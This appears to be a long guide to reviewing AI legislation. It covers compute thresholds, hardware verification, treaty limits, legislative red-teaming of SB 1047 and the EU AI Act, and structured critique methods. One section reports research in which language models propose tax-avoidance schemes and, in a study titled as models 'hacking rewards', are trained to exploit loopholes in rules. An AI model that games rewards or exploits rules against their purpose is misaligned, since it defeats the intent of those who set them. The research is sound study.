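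Even that limited gain matters for the laws now in force, because a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold. Heim and Koessler suggested setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. They also argued for leaving fine-tuning out of the count, assuming that it usually takes about 1 per cent of pre-training compute. That argument is weaker if developers use much more than that to teach models to reason.

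*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) warns that extra inference could make a model below the 10^26 threshold as powerful as one above it. However, many methods stop helping after a point, so a model at the level of GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute until researchers found better methods. Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models given additional training that lets them benefit from long reasoning. This is sensible, but if most new models get such training, the lower number will become the effective threshold and the law will cover many more developers.

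A law could instead count inference itself. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers making cloud companies track unusually large amounts of it, but concedes that this would be more intrusive because the companies would have to learn what their customers were doing. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) finds the idea insufficient for advanced AI agents. It is often unclear where one run of an agent ends and the next begins, several organisations can share the work, and some systems learn while they operate, which blurs the line between inference and training.

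In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU's law, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary approach, and found that none attached any duty to inference. It also rated 20 ways of governing models in use. The technology behind 15 of them is already in commercial products, but it found none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Ansari still considers training compute useful for a first screening. The most practical change to a draft law is probably to keep the training-compute threshold but require developers to test the finished system with the tools and reasoning time customers will have.

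### What hardware can verify

Compute laws mostly rely on what developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had an independent technical way to check those reports. The April paper rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules through hardware. Some have more than one rating because a simple version is ready but a secure one isn't.

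| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, software that estimates a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Meters inside chips that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, off-switches in hardware |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments approve them cryptographically |

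Domestic regulators can already do a fair amount with the first two rows. Software could estimate a chip's location from how long signals take to reach it, and one study Ansari cites puts the cost of setting up and running such a system at under $1 million over several years. Under cooperative conditions, classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work.

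Treaties need the third row most, because governments that distrust each other won't accept self-reported figures. One estimate is that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A treaty signed today that depended on them could not work fully until about 2032 at the earliest. Existing security features can't replace these meters. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can produce a signed record of what it ran, but in the systems Ansari reviewed this didn't work across several chips together, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

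Reviewers often object that a government could open a chip and defeat its controls. Ansari answers that the controls only have to be more expensive for companies to break than to obey, and to leave evidence when a state tampers with them, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. The political objection is harder to answer. A remote off-switch would give the few countries that make advanced chips power over everyone else's computers, and importing countries may refuse to buy chips that have one.

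The ratings are one author's judgments from published work, and Ansari chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. They are a good guide to which clauses need a closer look. If a bill depends on a mechanism from the lower half of the table, the reviewer should ask what the agency will do until that mechanism exists.

### Thresholds in proposed treaties

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, and Barten has co-written a treaty proposal. Only four of the proposals compared set numerical limits on training, and their lead authors are Aaron Scher, Ananthi Al Ramiah, Andrea Miotti and Anthony Aguirre. The last column of the table applies each proposal to the example model of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

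| Proposal | Training banned above | Oversight starts at | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 (monitoring) | Banned |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | No separate figure | Banned |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 (licence) | Needs a licence |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 (licence) | Needs a licence |

The most permissive proposed bans allow 1,000 times as much compute as the strictest. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found similar disagreement in earlier proposals, whose thresholds ranged from 10^21 to 10^25. Miotti co-wrote the 2023 proposal with the lowest threshold, but his later proposal starts licensing at 10,000 times as much compute. There is so little evidence about how much compute is dangerous that the thresholds mostly reflect how much risk each author will accept and what each thinks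 governments might sign.

A low limit is also harder to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre by its cooling equipment if it uses more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. At 100, the facility fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But a government that hides its facilities could also defeat the method at larger sizes.

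An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, and 40 per cent of that is a reasonable assumption for training. At that rate, a facility with 10,000 H100s would take roughly three days to reach 10^24 operations, a month to reach 10^25 and almost eight years to reach 10^27. Satellites are therefore useful for enforcing the two permissive treaty bans, but under the strictest one, a facility with only 1,000 chips could break the limit in a month. Scher and colleagues' proposal would supplement satellites by starting monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s and moving chips into supervised facilities, which makes it much more intrusive.

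### Koonin's case that nobody can verify AI development

Koonin, who doubted that governments could supervise AI companies as they supervise banks, also rejects the comparison with nuclear inspections. Nuclear weapons need enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials, which inspectors can visit and measure. Koonin argues that AI development has no equivalent, and writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". He says that the chips are sold commercially, the methods are public, and a data centre that trains a language model differs only in degree from one that forecasts the weather.

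The evidence on chips contradicts the strongest form of this claim, because there are factories to inspect and chips to count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

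Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on rented computers. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, as in the example above, training would take 6.3 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold and far below the American one. He has shown that governments would struggle to find training runs that their laws don't try to cover. Even a rented run leaves billing records with the cloud company, but those help only if the company cooperates.

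His argument gets stronger as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that if that compute falls threefold each year, a job that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024, which is in the range where satellites stop being reliable. *The Closing Window* adds that compute controls would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Developers have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections, according to Ansari's hardware study. Those models are small, but a rule based on finding one large building would miss bigger ones trained the same way.

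Koonin also doubts that governments would keep such an agreement, because the military advantages of AI give them a strong reason to cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten don't answer this objection. They leave out legal and sovereignty problems and don't model how the US and China would check each other's enforcement. They roughly estimate that perhaps a million chips have no known owner, enough to worry a government that already suspects its rival.

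Instead of a comprehensive treaty, Koonin recommends stronger defences, research into how models work, and narrow agreements on uses such as designing biological weapons. The narrow agreements may be easier to negotiate, but compute would be less useful for verifying them. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological models need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones. Koonin's best example of a workable check is a physical one, in which companies that make DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences.

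Governments can verify large training runs for now, but they can't verify most small ones. When a critic says compliance with a draft can't be verified, the drafter should ask what size of run the critic has in mind and whether a company or a government would be hiding it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule on AI chips, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered exports of advanced chips and model weights. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes the rule's three groups of countries. Trusted allies got easier access, countries of concern faced strict denials, and the rest got quotas of computing power. The rule restricted models based mainly on their training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

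Within four months, under a new administration, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because it burdened American industry and damaged diplomatic relations. The department made this decision before the comment period had closed.

Gupta and Reddie criticise both the rule and the way Commerce abandoned it. They argue that the rule used compute as a stand-in for military danger without defining that danger. Ukraine's armed forces run AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models on modest hardware. Chinese companies have trained leading language models on chips that complied with US export controls. The rule also rationed access according to a country's alliances and wealth, even though a small research group in a country with a quota might pose no threat.

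The Ukrainian example is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a control on frontier models can be worthwhile even if it does nothing about small military ones. The Chinese models are better evidence, because the US restricted chips partly to slow the development of such models. But they don't show how much further their developers would have got with unrestricted chips.

The criticism of the rescission is more convincing. Commerce cited the rule's costs but, Gupta and Reddie found, didn't address the weapons risks the rule was supposed to reduce. In December 2025 the government went further and approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Both decisions may have been right, but without a stated harm and a way to measure it, nobody outside the government could check whether they were. Reviewers of the next chip control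 should ask the drafter to name the harm in the text and say what evidence would justify tightening, relaxing or ending the rule.

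## Testing how a law would be enforced and misused

Reviewers can accept a bill's goal and its thresholds and still worry about how people will use it. Legislative red-teaming addresses that worry with a method from computer security, where companies hire people to attack their systems before criminals do. It has five steps:

1. Pick someone who will have powers or duties under the law.
2. Write down what that person stands to gain or lose, such as a promotion or a product launch.
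3. Find the clause that gives them leverage.
4. Play out a specific case, including how other people respond.
5. Propose wording that closes the gap, then run the case again.

In *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, Chilson (2024) applied the first four steps to California's SB 1047 shortly before the legislature's final votes. He is a lawyer and computer scientist who had held a senior post at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. He had opposed the bill from the start.

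### An ambitious prosecutor and a hostile official

Chilson relies on public choice theory, a field of political economy that considers officials' own incentives. A prosecutor's career benefits from winning cases against big companies. The prosecutor doesn't need a judgment to win, because companies often settle to avoid the cost of a trial, even when they think the law is on their side. Most of the FTC's consumer protection cases end in settlements, which usually require the company to follow a list of conditions for 20 years.

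His first case is set in 2030. A security company sends out a faulty update, and millions of computers in California stop working. A small subcontractor's tool, which relied partly on a large developer's AI model, had checked the update. The outage hits airlines and an electricity company and costs about $400 million. One woman suffers severe kidney damage when her home dialysis machine fails.

The prosecutor targets the AI developer, which has the most money and the most famous name. SB 1047 defined "critical harm" partly by a $500 million threshold, which the $400 million outage doesn't meet. But the definition also included other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity", and the prosecutor argues that $400 million is comparable to $500 million. The bill required developers to take reasonable care, and the prosecutor treats the outage itself as the best evidence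 that this developer didn't. The developer has also had to file safety documents with the state, which the prosecutor can search for mistakes before suing.

A judge might answer that the legislature chose $500 million for a reason and that a general clause can't lower it. Chilson doesn't discuss how a court would choose between these readings or offer better wording. One fix would be to say that purely financial losses count only above $500 million. The prosecutor would then have to rely on the dialysis patient's injury, which is serious but far less severe than the mass casualties mentioned elsewhere in the definition.

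As evidence that officials behave like this, Chilson cites the FTC's $5 billion settlement with Facebook. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had acquired data from about 50 million Facebook profiles. He says there is no evidence that this injured any user, but Facebook was already bound by an earlier settlement, so the FTC could accuse it of procedural failures. Chilson chose this single case, and people who consider a loss of privacy an injury will see it differently. But it does support his point that existing paperwork duties make a company easier to pursue after a scandal.

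In Chilson's second case, an official looks for a way to use the bill to halt AI development, even though no disaster has occurred. An earlier version required developers to certify a model's safety before training it, so the official could have claimed that training had to wait until the agency accepted the certificate. The later version only required developers to "transmit" a copy of their safety plan, which Chilson thought made the claim harder, but not impossible, to defend. The official could also investigate each plan on arrival, ask a court to stop development in the meantime, or issue guidance that reasonable care rules out open-source releases. Adding a sentence that allows developers to proceed once they have sent the plan would address the claim about approval, but the power to issue guidance would need a separate limit.

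Anthropic had also objected that an earlier version let the attorney general sue for negligence when no disaster had occurred, according to Fortune (2024).

The governor vetoed SB 1047 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025), so nobody learned how prosecutors would have used it. Chilson had ended his article by announcing a red-teaming programme for AI legislation and inviting volunteers. There is no obvious public record of the programme since then. It may have lapsed or advised legislators privately.

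### What the method leaves out

A red team can show that an abuse is possible without showing that it is likely. Reviewers can reduce this problem by putting a rough probability on each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outage like Chilson's has happened:

- There is a 50 per cent chance that the prosecutor investigates the developer.
- Half of the developers under investigation settle, so the overall chance of a settlement is 25 per cent.
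- The other half go to court. There is a 30 per cent chance that the judge accepts the "comparable severity" argument and, if so, a 50 per cent chance that the judge finds the developer careless.

The developer's chance of losing in court is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 4 per cent, but its chance of paying a settlement is six or seven times as high. On these numbers, the drafter should worry mostly about the cost of fighting a weak case, and could let a judge decide early in the case whether the harm was large enough. Someone who thinks judges would dismiss such cases quickly can dispute one of the numbers instead of the whole scenario.

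Red teams also tend to overlook courts and budgets. In Chilson's scenario, the hostile official always has enough staff, and no judge denies a request to halt development. A fair exercise would also account for the protections already in the bill. Salib (2025) points out in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* that SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act both capped penalties and barred private lawsuits.

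Salib mainly criticizes people who call for AI safety laws in general but oppose each actual bill. Their objections are often true, he argues, but would apply to any law, since every statute has some vague terms and every enforcer has limited resources and may use them badly. Reviewers can use this point to separate flaws in a particular bill from problems common to all laws. The worry that a prosecutor might stretch the word "reasonable" applies to a great deal of negligence law, so it is a weak objection to SB 1047 in particular. But two clauses in the bill create the worry about "comparable severity", and a drafter can fix it. Salib notes that after critics complained, the bill's sponsors tightened vague wording about when a model had caused a disaster.

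He would also have critics explain what better law is realistically available before they reject the proposed one. That is a good test for someone deciding how to vote, but a reviewer trying to improve the draft doesn't need to meet it, because pointing out a bad clause is useful even if the bill deserves to become law.

Reviewers can also choose to red-team only the bills they dislike. The Abundance Institute's *AI* (2025), a slide presentation for Montana legislators from Chilson's organisation, lists California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act among policies not to follow. It recommends a "right to compute", which Montana had already adopted. That right could be abused too, for example by a developer invoking it to delay an order against a dangerous model. Supporters have the opposite bias. Chilson says that SB 1047's supporters dismissed concerns as fanciful, and that its sponsors later acted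 on those concerns. An organiser could ask each reviewer to red-team one bill they support and one they oppose, using the same set of actors for both.

### Playing the evasive developer and the weak agency

Both of Chilson's cases involve officials who do too much. He mentioned an auditor who satisfies the letter of the law while keeping the client happy, but he didn't work through that case.

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, looked for ways a company could get around the EU's AI Act. They kept a scenario only if the company would comply with the letter of the law, defeat its purpose and gain something by doing so. The last condition rules out scenarios in which a company acts against its own interests. Compliance is estimated to cost up to €400,000 for some systems, while fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue, so a company has good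 reason to avoid the Act's duties without openly breaking them.

They searched the Act's scope, its exemptions and the categories that determine how strict the rules are:

- **Scope.** A company could put an employee between the AI system's advice and the customer, then argue that the system isn't autonomous enough to count. People tend to rely too much on AI advice, so the harm might be just as great.
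- **Exemptions.** A company could describe commercial work as research, because the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Japan used a similar exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.
- **Categories.** A company could use a large model to train a smaller one that stays below the Act's compute threshold, or publish results only from tests on which its model looks weak.

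Some of these tricks might fail in court. Google once argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply because its processing took place on remote servers. A judge let the case continue, emphasizing that people in Illinois had taken and uploaded the photographs. The AI Act's drafters also foresaw part of the problem and said in a recital that the Act covers foreign systems whose output is intended for use in the EU. Yew and colleagues accept that courts may close some gaps. Because the Act was new, they had few examples of companies avoiding it and relied heavily on cases from other industries.

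They suggest clarifying that the Act still covers an AI system when a human or ordinary software is added to it, and having independent assessors check companies' risk assessments. The Act was already law by then, so some of these suggestions would need an amendment, though the drafters of technical standards could still use others.

An agency can also do too little to enforce a law. Salib describes the legal scholar Kevin Frazier's objection to the RAISE Act, which was that New York's attorney general would have too few resources and would use them badly. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* sets out the more optimistic view of the bill's sponsor, who argued that the attorney general had already won cases and settlements over data security, and that without enforcement companies would compete to do less. That record is encouraging, but an inadequate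 test of a frontier model is harder to recognise than a data breach.

The weak agency and the ambitious prosecutor may be the same office. An office without the budget to read safety plans as they arrive may wait for a disaster and then sue the best-known company involved.

The table applies all four roles to the version of SB 1047 that Chilson reviewed. The last column suggests possible fixes.

| Actor | Source of leverage | What happens | Possible fix |
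|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious prosecutor | The "comparable severity" clause | Sues over a $400 million outage | Count purely financial losses only above $500 million |
| Official who wants to halt AI | The duty to send in a safety plan | Investigates every plan and seeks court orders | Let developers proceed once they have sent the plan |
| Developer complying on paper | The freedom to write its own plan | Writes a vague plan and follows it | Require the plan to name tests and the results that would stop a release |
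| Agency too weak to act | Discretion over which plans to examine | Leaves plans unread until a disaster | Fund and require a yearly check of some plans |

Playing all four roles shows where fixes conflict. Letting the agency reject vague plans would discourage them, but it would also give the hostile official a veto over development. As a compromise, the agency could order a rewrite by a deadline, with a right of appeal, while work continues. Similarly, Chilson counted the removal of fees on developers as an improvement to SB 1047, but someone playing the weak agency would have asked how to pay for enforcement without them.

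### Trials with real participants

In a tabletop exercise, different people play the roles while a facilitator reveals events in stages. The prosecutor then has to answer a capable defence lawyer, which doesn't happen when one person writes every part. For an AI bill, one team could play the developer and another the attorney general's office, limited to that office's actual budget and staff. A retired judge could rule on their arguments, and a note-taker could record which clause each side relied on.

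Published tabletop exercises on AI bills are hard to find. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond*, by Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, describes a tabletop exercise about AI in schools, but the exercise explored how people might use the technology, not how officials might enforce a law.

Policy prototyping is better documented. In this method, the people who would have to follow a draft rule try it out. Meta runs a policy prototyping programme called Open Loop. In an early trial, which ran from September to November 2020, ten European AI businesses spent four weeks applying a risk assessment framework to their own projects, according to Open Loop's *Automated Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA)*.

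Open Loop (2022) tested parts of the draft AI Act in June and July 2022, in partnership with two Estonian ministries and Malta's Digital Innovation Authority. According to Open Loop's announcement of the results, 62 participants from more than 50 companies commented on whether selected articles were clear and feasible. The programme produced five reports, including one on the article about regulatory sandboxes.

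*Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative* (Andrade and Zarra, 2023) reports that the 2022 trial produced six recommendations for making the Act clearer, more feasible and more effective. Whittaker's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, puts determining companies' roles first. Yew and colleagues identified the same weakness from the opposite direction. The Act places its heaviest duties on the "provider" of an AI system, so a company that is unsure whether it is the provider and one that hopes not to be can both exploit the same ambiguity.

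Meta had a stake in the findings because it develops AI models and does business in Europe. Andrade and Zarra worked on AI policy at the company. A later Open Loop project called for "urgent and ambitious reform" in Europe and criticised "zero-risk" enforcement. Regulators, academics and civil society groups belonged to the wider consortium, but the participants who tested the articles came from companies with an interest in lighter duties.

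Findings about clarity are easier to trust, especially if the organiser measures them. For example, the organiser could give every company the same description of a product and ask who its provider is. If half name one firm and half name another, the draft is unclear, whatever anyone's motives. Findings about feasibility are more convincing when companies carry out what the draft requires, as in the 2020 trial, than when they only comment on the text. Neither kind of trial is likely to uncover deliberate evasion, because companies have little reason to show regulators their best ways around the law.

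### Searching for loopholes with language models

Researchers have begun to automate part of this work, mostly with tax law, where loopholes are common and profits are easy to measure.

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, translated a selection of tax and company laws into formal rules. A program then tried many ways for a multinational company to set up subsidiaries and license its patents. The researchers compared only plans in which the company did the same business in the same countries, so without loopholes the after-tax profits should have been nearly equal. Instead, the profits fell into groups separated by sharp jumps. Two Dutch tax provisions were unusually common in the most profitable group, and both were part of a scheme that companies had used for roughly two decades.

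The researchers already knew about this scheme and had included the laws that made it possible, so they showed that the program could recover a known loophole, which is easier than finding a new one. Translating law into formal rules is also slow and expensive, which makes the approach hard to extend to a whole legal system.

Language models can read the statute directly, without the translation. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) collected 36 known American tax schemes. For each scheme, they gave two models the relevant laws, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, then asked for a strategy. A tax expert judged that OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working strategy in 11 of 36 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in 7. One of o1-preview's strategies, which appeared to be new, used a shared investment fund to give the taxpayer most of a loss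 while other investors took most of the matching gain.

Models were less reliable at recognising strategies that don't work. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that the scheme would definitely fail. Three newer models still judged between 12 and 20 of the broken schemes legally viable. When asked whether the schemes were correct, a stricter standard, all three models rejected all 36, but this isn't an independent result because the researchers had rewritten the broken steps until the models did so. These mistakes are expensive to catch, because many American tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures probably understate what current ones can do.

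In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real sets of rules that authorities had later amended to close loopholes, on subjects from drug patents to airline tickets. They removed the amendments and had a language model propose plans for scoring well under the old rules, while a simulator worked out the results. The researchers trained the model to produce higher-scoring plans but never told it to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited one, their system added a rule against it and continued the search.

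The trained model's plans matched 61 per cent of the real amendments, where a match means that a plan used a weakness the amendment had closed. About 91 per cent of its plans matched at least one amendment. Sampling many plans from the untrained model already matched 54 per cent of the amendments, and 84 per cent of those plans matched at least one, so training helped less than the first figures suggest. A review team could try sampling from an untrained model, which costs less than training one.

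For drug patents, the first new rule matched a reform that Congress passed in 2003, and the next ones resembled limits from a 2013 Supreme Court decision. Later rules resembled bills that Congress hasn't passed. The model's original training data may have described some of these loopholes. That is unlikely to explain all of the results, since the model also found about half of the loopholes that the researchers had planted in invented rules.

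A reviewer can't assume that 91 per cent of a model's warnings about a new bill will be correct, because Liu and colleagues chose rules that were known to have loopholes, whereas a new bill's loopholes, if any, are not yet known. They used another language model to identify matches. Its results agreed with human judgments on 93 of 100 examples, but it sometimes gave too much credit to broad plans. One airline plan matched nine of ten amendments, partly because it combined so many tricks. Liu and colleagues describe such output as hypotheses that experts in the field need to check.

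In longer runs, the system's repairs often banned the wording of a trick without removing what made it profitable, and the model found a version that obeyed the new rule and worked the same way. This is a reason to rerun a case after changing a clause. In the SB 1047 example, raising the $500 million threshold would not defeat the prosecutor's argument, because they could still use "comparable severity" to argue for a lower figure.

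These experiments used existing or invented rules, not a live AI bill. A review team could adapt the method by asking a model to play each of the four roles in the table and quote the clause it relies on. The team could quickly discard scenarios that misquote the bill and send the rest to a lawyer. It would also need to decide what to publish, since a list of loopholes also helps people who want to evade the law. Blair-Stanek and colleagues released five of their 36 schemes and shared the full set with researchers at the US tax authority. A team reviewing a bill could tell the drafter about a problem first, then publish it once the wording has changed or the drafter has refused to change it.

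## Running the written critique, the discussion and the revision

Once a panel is in place and has started finding faults, the organiser needs a way to turn its criticism into better text. This procedure should suit most bills:

1. Freeze the draft. Give it a version number and line numbers, and don't change it until the critiques are in. Otherwise reviewers end up criticising different bills.
2. Send every reviewer the same five or six questions, with room for anything the questions miss.
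3. Collect written critiques before the reviewers talk to each other or see each other's work.
4. Merge the critiques into one list of points without names, and have reviewers privately rate how serious each point is.
5. Hold a discussion, but only of the points on which the ratings differ.
6. Have one person revise the text and mark every change.
7. Publish a table that answers each point, including those the drafter rejected.

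The questions should be specific enough that an answer can be wrong. For example, "Who would have to do something new under section 4, and could they do it?" will get more useful replies than "What do you think of section 4?"

For each point in a critique, the reviewer should name a passage, ask for a change and give a reason. LawAI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), on California's draft report, is a good example. In one numbered comment, LawAI quotes the draft's sentence about disputes defaulting to the courts, says its tone may suggest scepticism about liability, and asks for the report to highlight that liability can reduce risk cheaply without discouraging innovation. The drafter can accept or refuse that request without guessing what the reviewer wanted.

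For each disagreement that comes up in the discussion, the moderator should first find out what kind it is. If two reviewers read a clause differently, the clause needs rewording, whoever is right. If they disagree about a fact, someone should check it. If they disagree about how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety, more discussion probably won't help, and the panel can give the drafter two versions of the clause to choose from. Large reviews may have to split into working groups, as the EU's did for its code of practice.

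### Whether writing first beats meeting

Meetings have well-known faults: groups hurry towards a decision, junior members keep quiet and dominant people get too much influence. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, tested whether more structured methods avoid these faults. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, mostly of four to six people, with 11 for each of four methods. Every group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000, given that it was 4.1 per cent in 1900.

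| Method | What the group did | Average error, in percentage points | Compared with meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meeting | Talked until it settled on an answer | 7.21 | |
| Prediction market | Traded contracts that paid out according to the right answer | 7.07 | 2% smaller |
| Nominal group | Estimated alone, talked, then estimated alone again | 5.92 | 18% smaller |
| Delphi | Estimated anonymously, read everyone's estimates and comments, then estimated again | 5.62 | 22% smaller |

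The overall differences were not statistically significant, but with only 11 groups per method, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Delphi beat meetings on two individual questions and did worse on none. It was also the only method that clearly improved on a simple average of the members' first guesses. So most of the gain over one person's guess came from collecting several guesses, and the interaction added little.

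Earlier results are broadly similar. A 1999 review by Rowe and Wright found that Delphi was more accurate than unstructured groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Graefe and Armstrong excluded two studies that didn't measure accuracy on numerical estimates, which left three in favor of Delphi and one against. One study found that nominal groups had an advantage over meetings, and another found none. Armstrong was hardly neutral, since he had published an article in 2006 advising people to avoid face-to-face meetings, but his own experiment supported that advice only weakly.

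Nobody in these studies was looking for loopholes in a bill. The students all had roughly the same general knowledge, and no boss was present. Graefe and Armstrong expected structure to help more when people know different things and when rank matters, as on a panel of a law professor, an engineer and a former prosecutor. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The case for writing first therefore rests partly on common sense. It takes almost no extra effort, and once reviewers have heard each other, nobody can recover what they would have said alone.

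The one advantage of meetings is that people like them. Participants rated nominal groups best on most measures and ordinary meetings second. But they had the least confidence in the answers from ordinary meetings and the most in those from Delphi. Having reviewers write alone, talk, and then write alone again seems a good compromise for a bill, because they are more likely to defend the result if they enjoyed the process.

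Anonymity doesn't remove all social pressure. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, recommend wider use of Delphi but warn that it may still lead to conformity. A reviewer who learns that five others rated a problem as minor may lower their own rating without learning anything new about the problem. The organiser should therefore send reviewers the reasons along with the ratings, and ask anyone who changes a rating to say why.

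### Three kinds of criticism of one proposal

In early 2025, Dean Ball, a policy writer and then a fellow at Fathom, proposed that states license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would get a safe harbour from all tort liability in the state, meaning protection from lawsuits over harm caused to others. He published the idea in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, as *Putting Private Governance into Action*, and asked for criticism. He got it in three formats, and in April he published a longer version, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

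Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, tried a line-by-line exchange because he didn't have time to write the long response he had considered. He commented on a Google Docs copy of the post, Ball answered some of the comments, and they published the result. Brundage says in *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal* that the exchange reaches no conclusion. He wasn't sure he endorsed all his own comments, since Ball had given thoughtful replies, and he had more to say in return but had to move on. He doesn't identify any point that either man conceded. The format took little time or effort, but the exchange stopped before either man had to decide anything. It would have helped if each had finished by listing what he now accepted and what he still disputed.

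Ball's clearest concessions are in the Hyperdimensional comment thread. One reader thought full exemption "a bit too extreme" because companies need a reason to care about outcomes as well as procedures. Ball suggested two ways to soften it. Above a certain size of harm, the safe harbour could become a rebuttable presumption, so that a court would assume the developer had taken proper care unless the other side proved otherwise. Or a company could become liable retroactively if the harm was bad enough for it to lose its certificate. He kept the main idea, arguing that companies tend to ignore risks large enough to bankrupt them and that courts would handle smaller cases badly.

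Another reader asked what would happen if a certified startup's AI agent, meant to give financial advice to elderly people, swindled them out of millions. Ball said it would depend partly on whether the developer had deployed the model itself or sold it to another firm. His original text didn't make that distinction, but the April paper limited the safe harbour to misuse by others and left developers liable for harm from their own use of a model. The question about specific victims seems to have tested the clause better than a general complaint about its breadth.

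The open thread also drew a comment from someone who worked in mortgage finance, whom an organiser might not have thought to invite. The commenter described a similar system, in which government-backed bodies set standards and private lenders apply them. They said that bad loans can take years to fail, an understaffed supervisor attracts weaker firms, and many people who behaved badly before 2008 soon returned to the industry. Ball's plan relied on revoking licences after serious misconduct, which could come too late if problems take years to appear.

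The third format was a short memo. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht supported the proposal's general direction and suggested no changes to its wording. His most serious objection was that a developer who believes it is about to release a world-changing system won't be very worried about lawsuits, and so has little reason to join a voluntary scheme when oversight matters most. The government would need its own capacity to step in, but might let that capacity decay if private bodies did the everyday work. He also worried that officials would exempt models they considered important to national security. Finally, he pointed out that the scheme depends on developers continuing to fear liability, which removes a reason to reform liability law.

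The April paper kept the scheme voluntary. Narrowing a safe harbour is easier than answering Leicht, whose objection applies to any voluntary version of the scheme.

### The response table

Ball published no table of responses, but his replies and the April paper contain enough to reconstruct part of one.

| Point raised | Ball's reply | April paper | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption from tort liability goes too far | It could be softened for large harms | Covers only misuse by others; offers a rebuttable presumption as an option | Partly accepted |
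| Would a startup be immune if its own agent swindled people? | Depends partly on who deployed the model | Developers stay liable for their own use | Clarified |
| Safety tests aren't good enough to support a certificate | Largely true, but improving | Doesn't make certification wait for better tests | Not accepted |
| Developers will choose the laxest certifier | If it loses its licence, every company it covers loses protection | Keeps that rule; suggests limits on staff from industry | Rejected, with reasons |
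| The state would be subsidising AI development | None visible | Keeps the scheme | Unanswered |

Two changes in the table correspond to readers' points, but Ball may have thought of them independently. The paper's acknowledgements list Brundage among several dozen people who helped in various ways, but don't attribute any particular change to him.

In a formal review, the organiser should summarise the reviewers' points in the first column before the drafter sees the table, because drafters who summarise their own critics tend to make the objections easier to answer. Each reviewer should also confirm that the summary of their point is fair. The table needs a line reference for each change and a short reason for each refusal. "Outside the scope of the bill" and "the sponsor disagrees" are both legitimate reasons, and a reviewer who reads the second will know not to send more evidence.

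### A symposium where the critique was the draft

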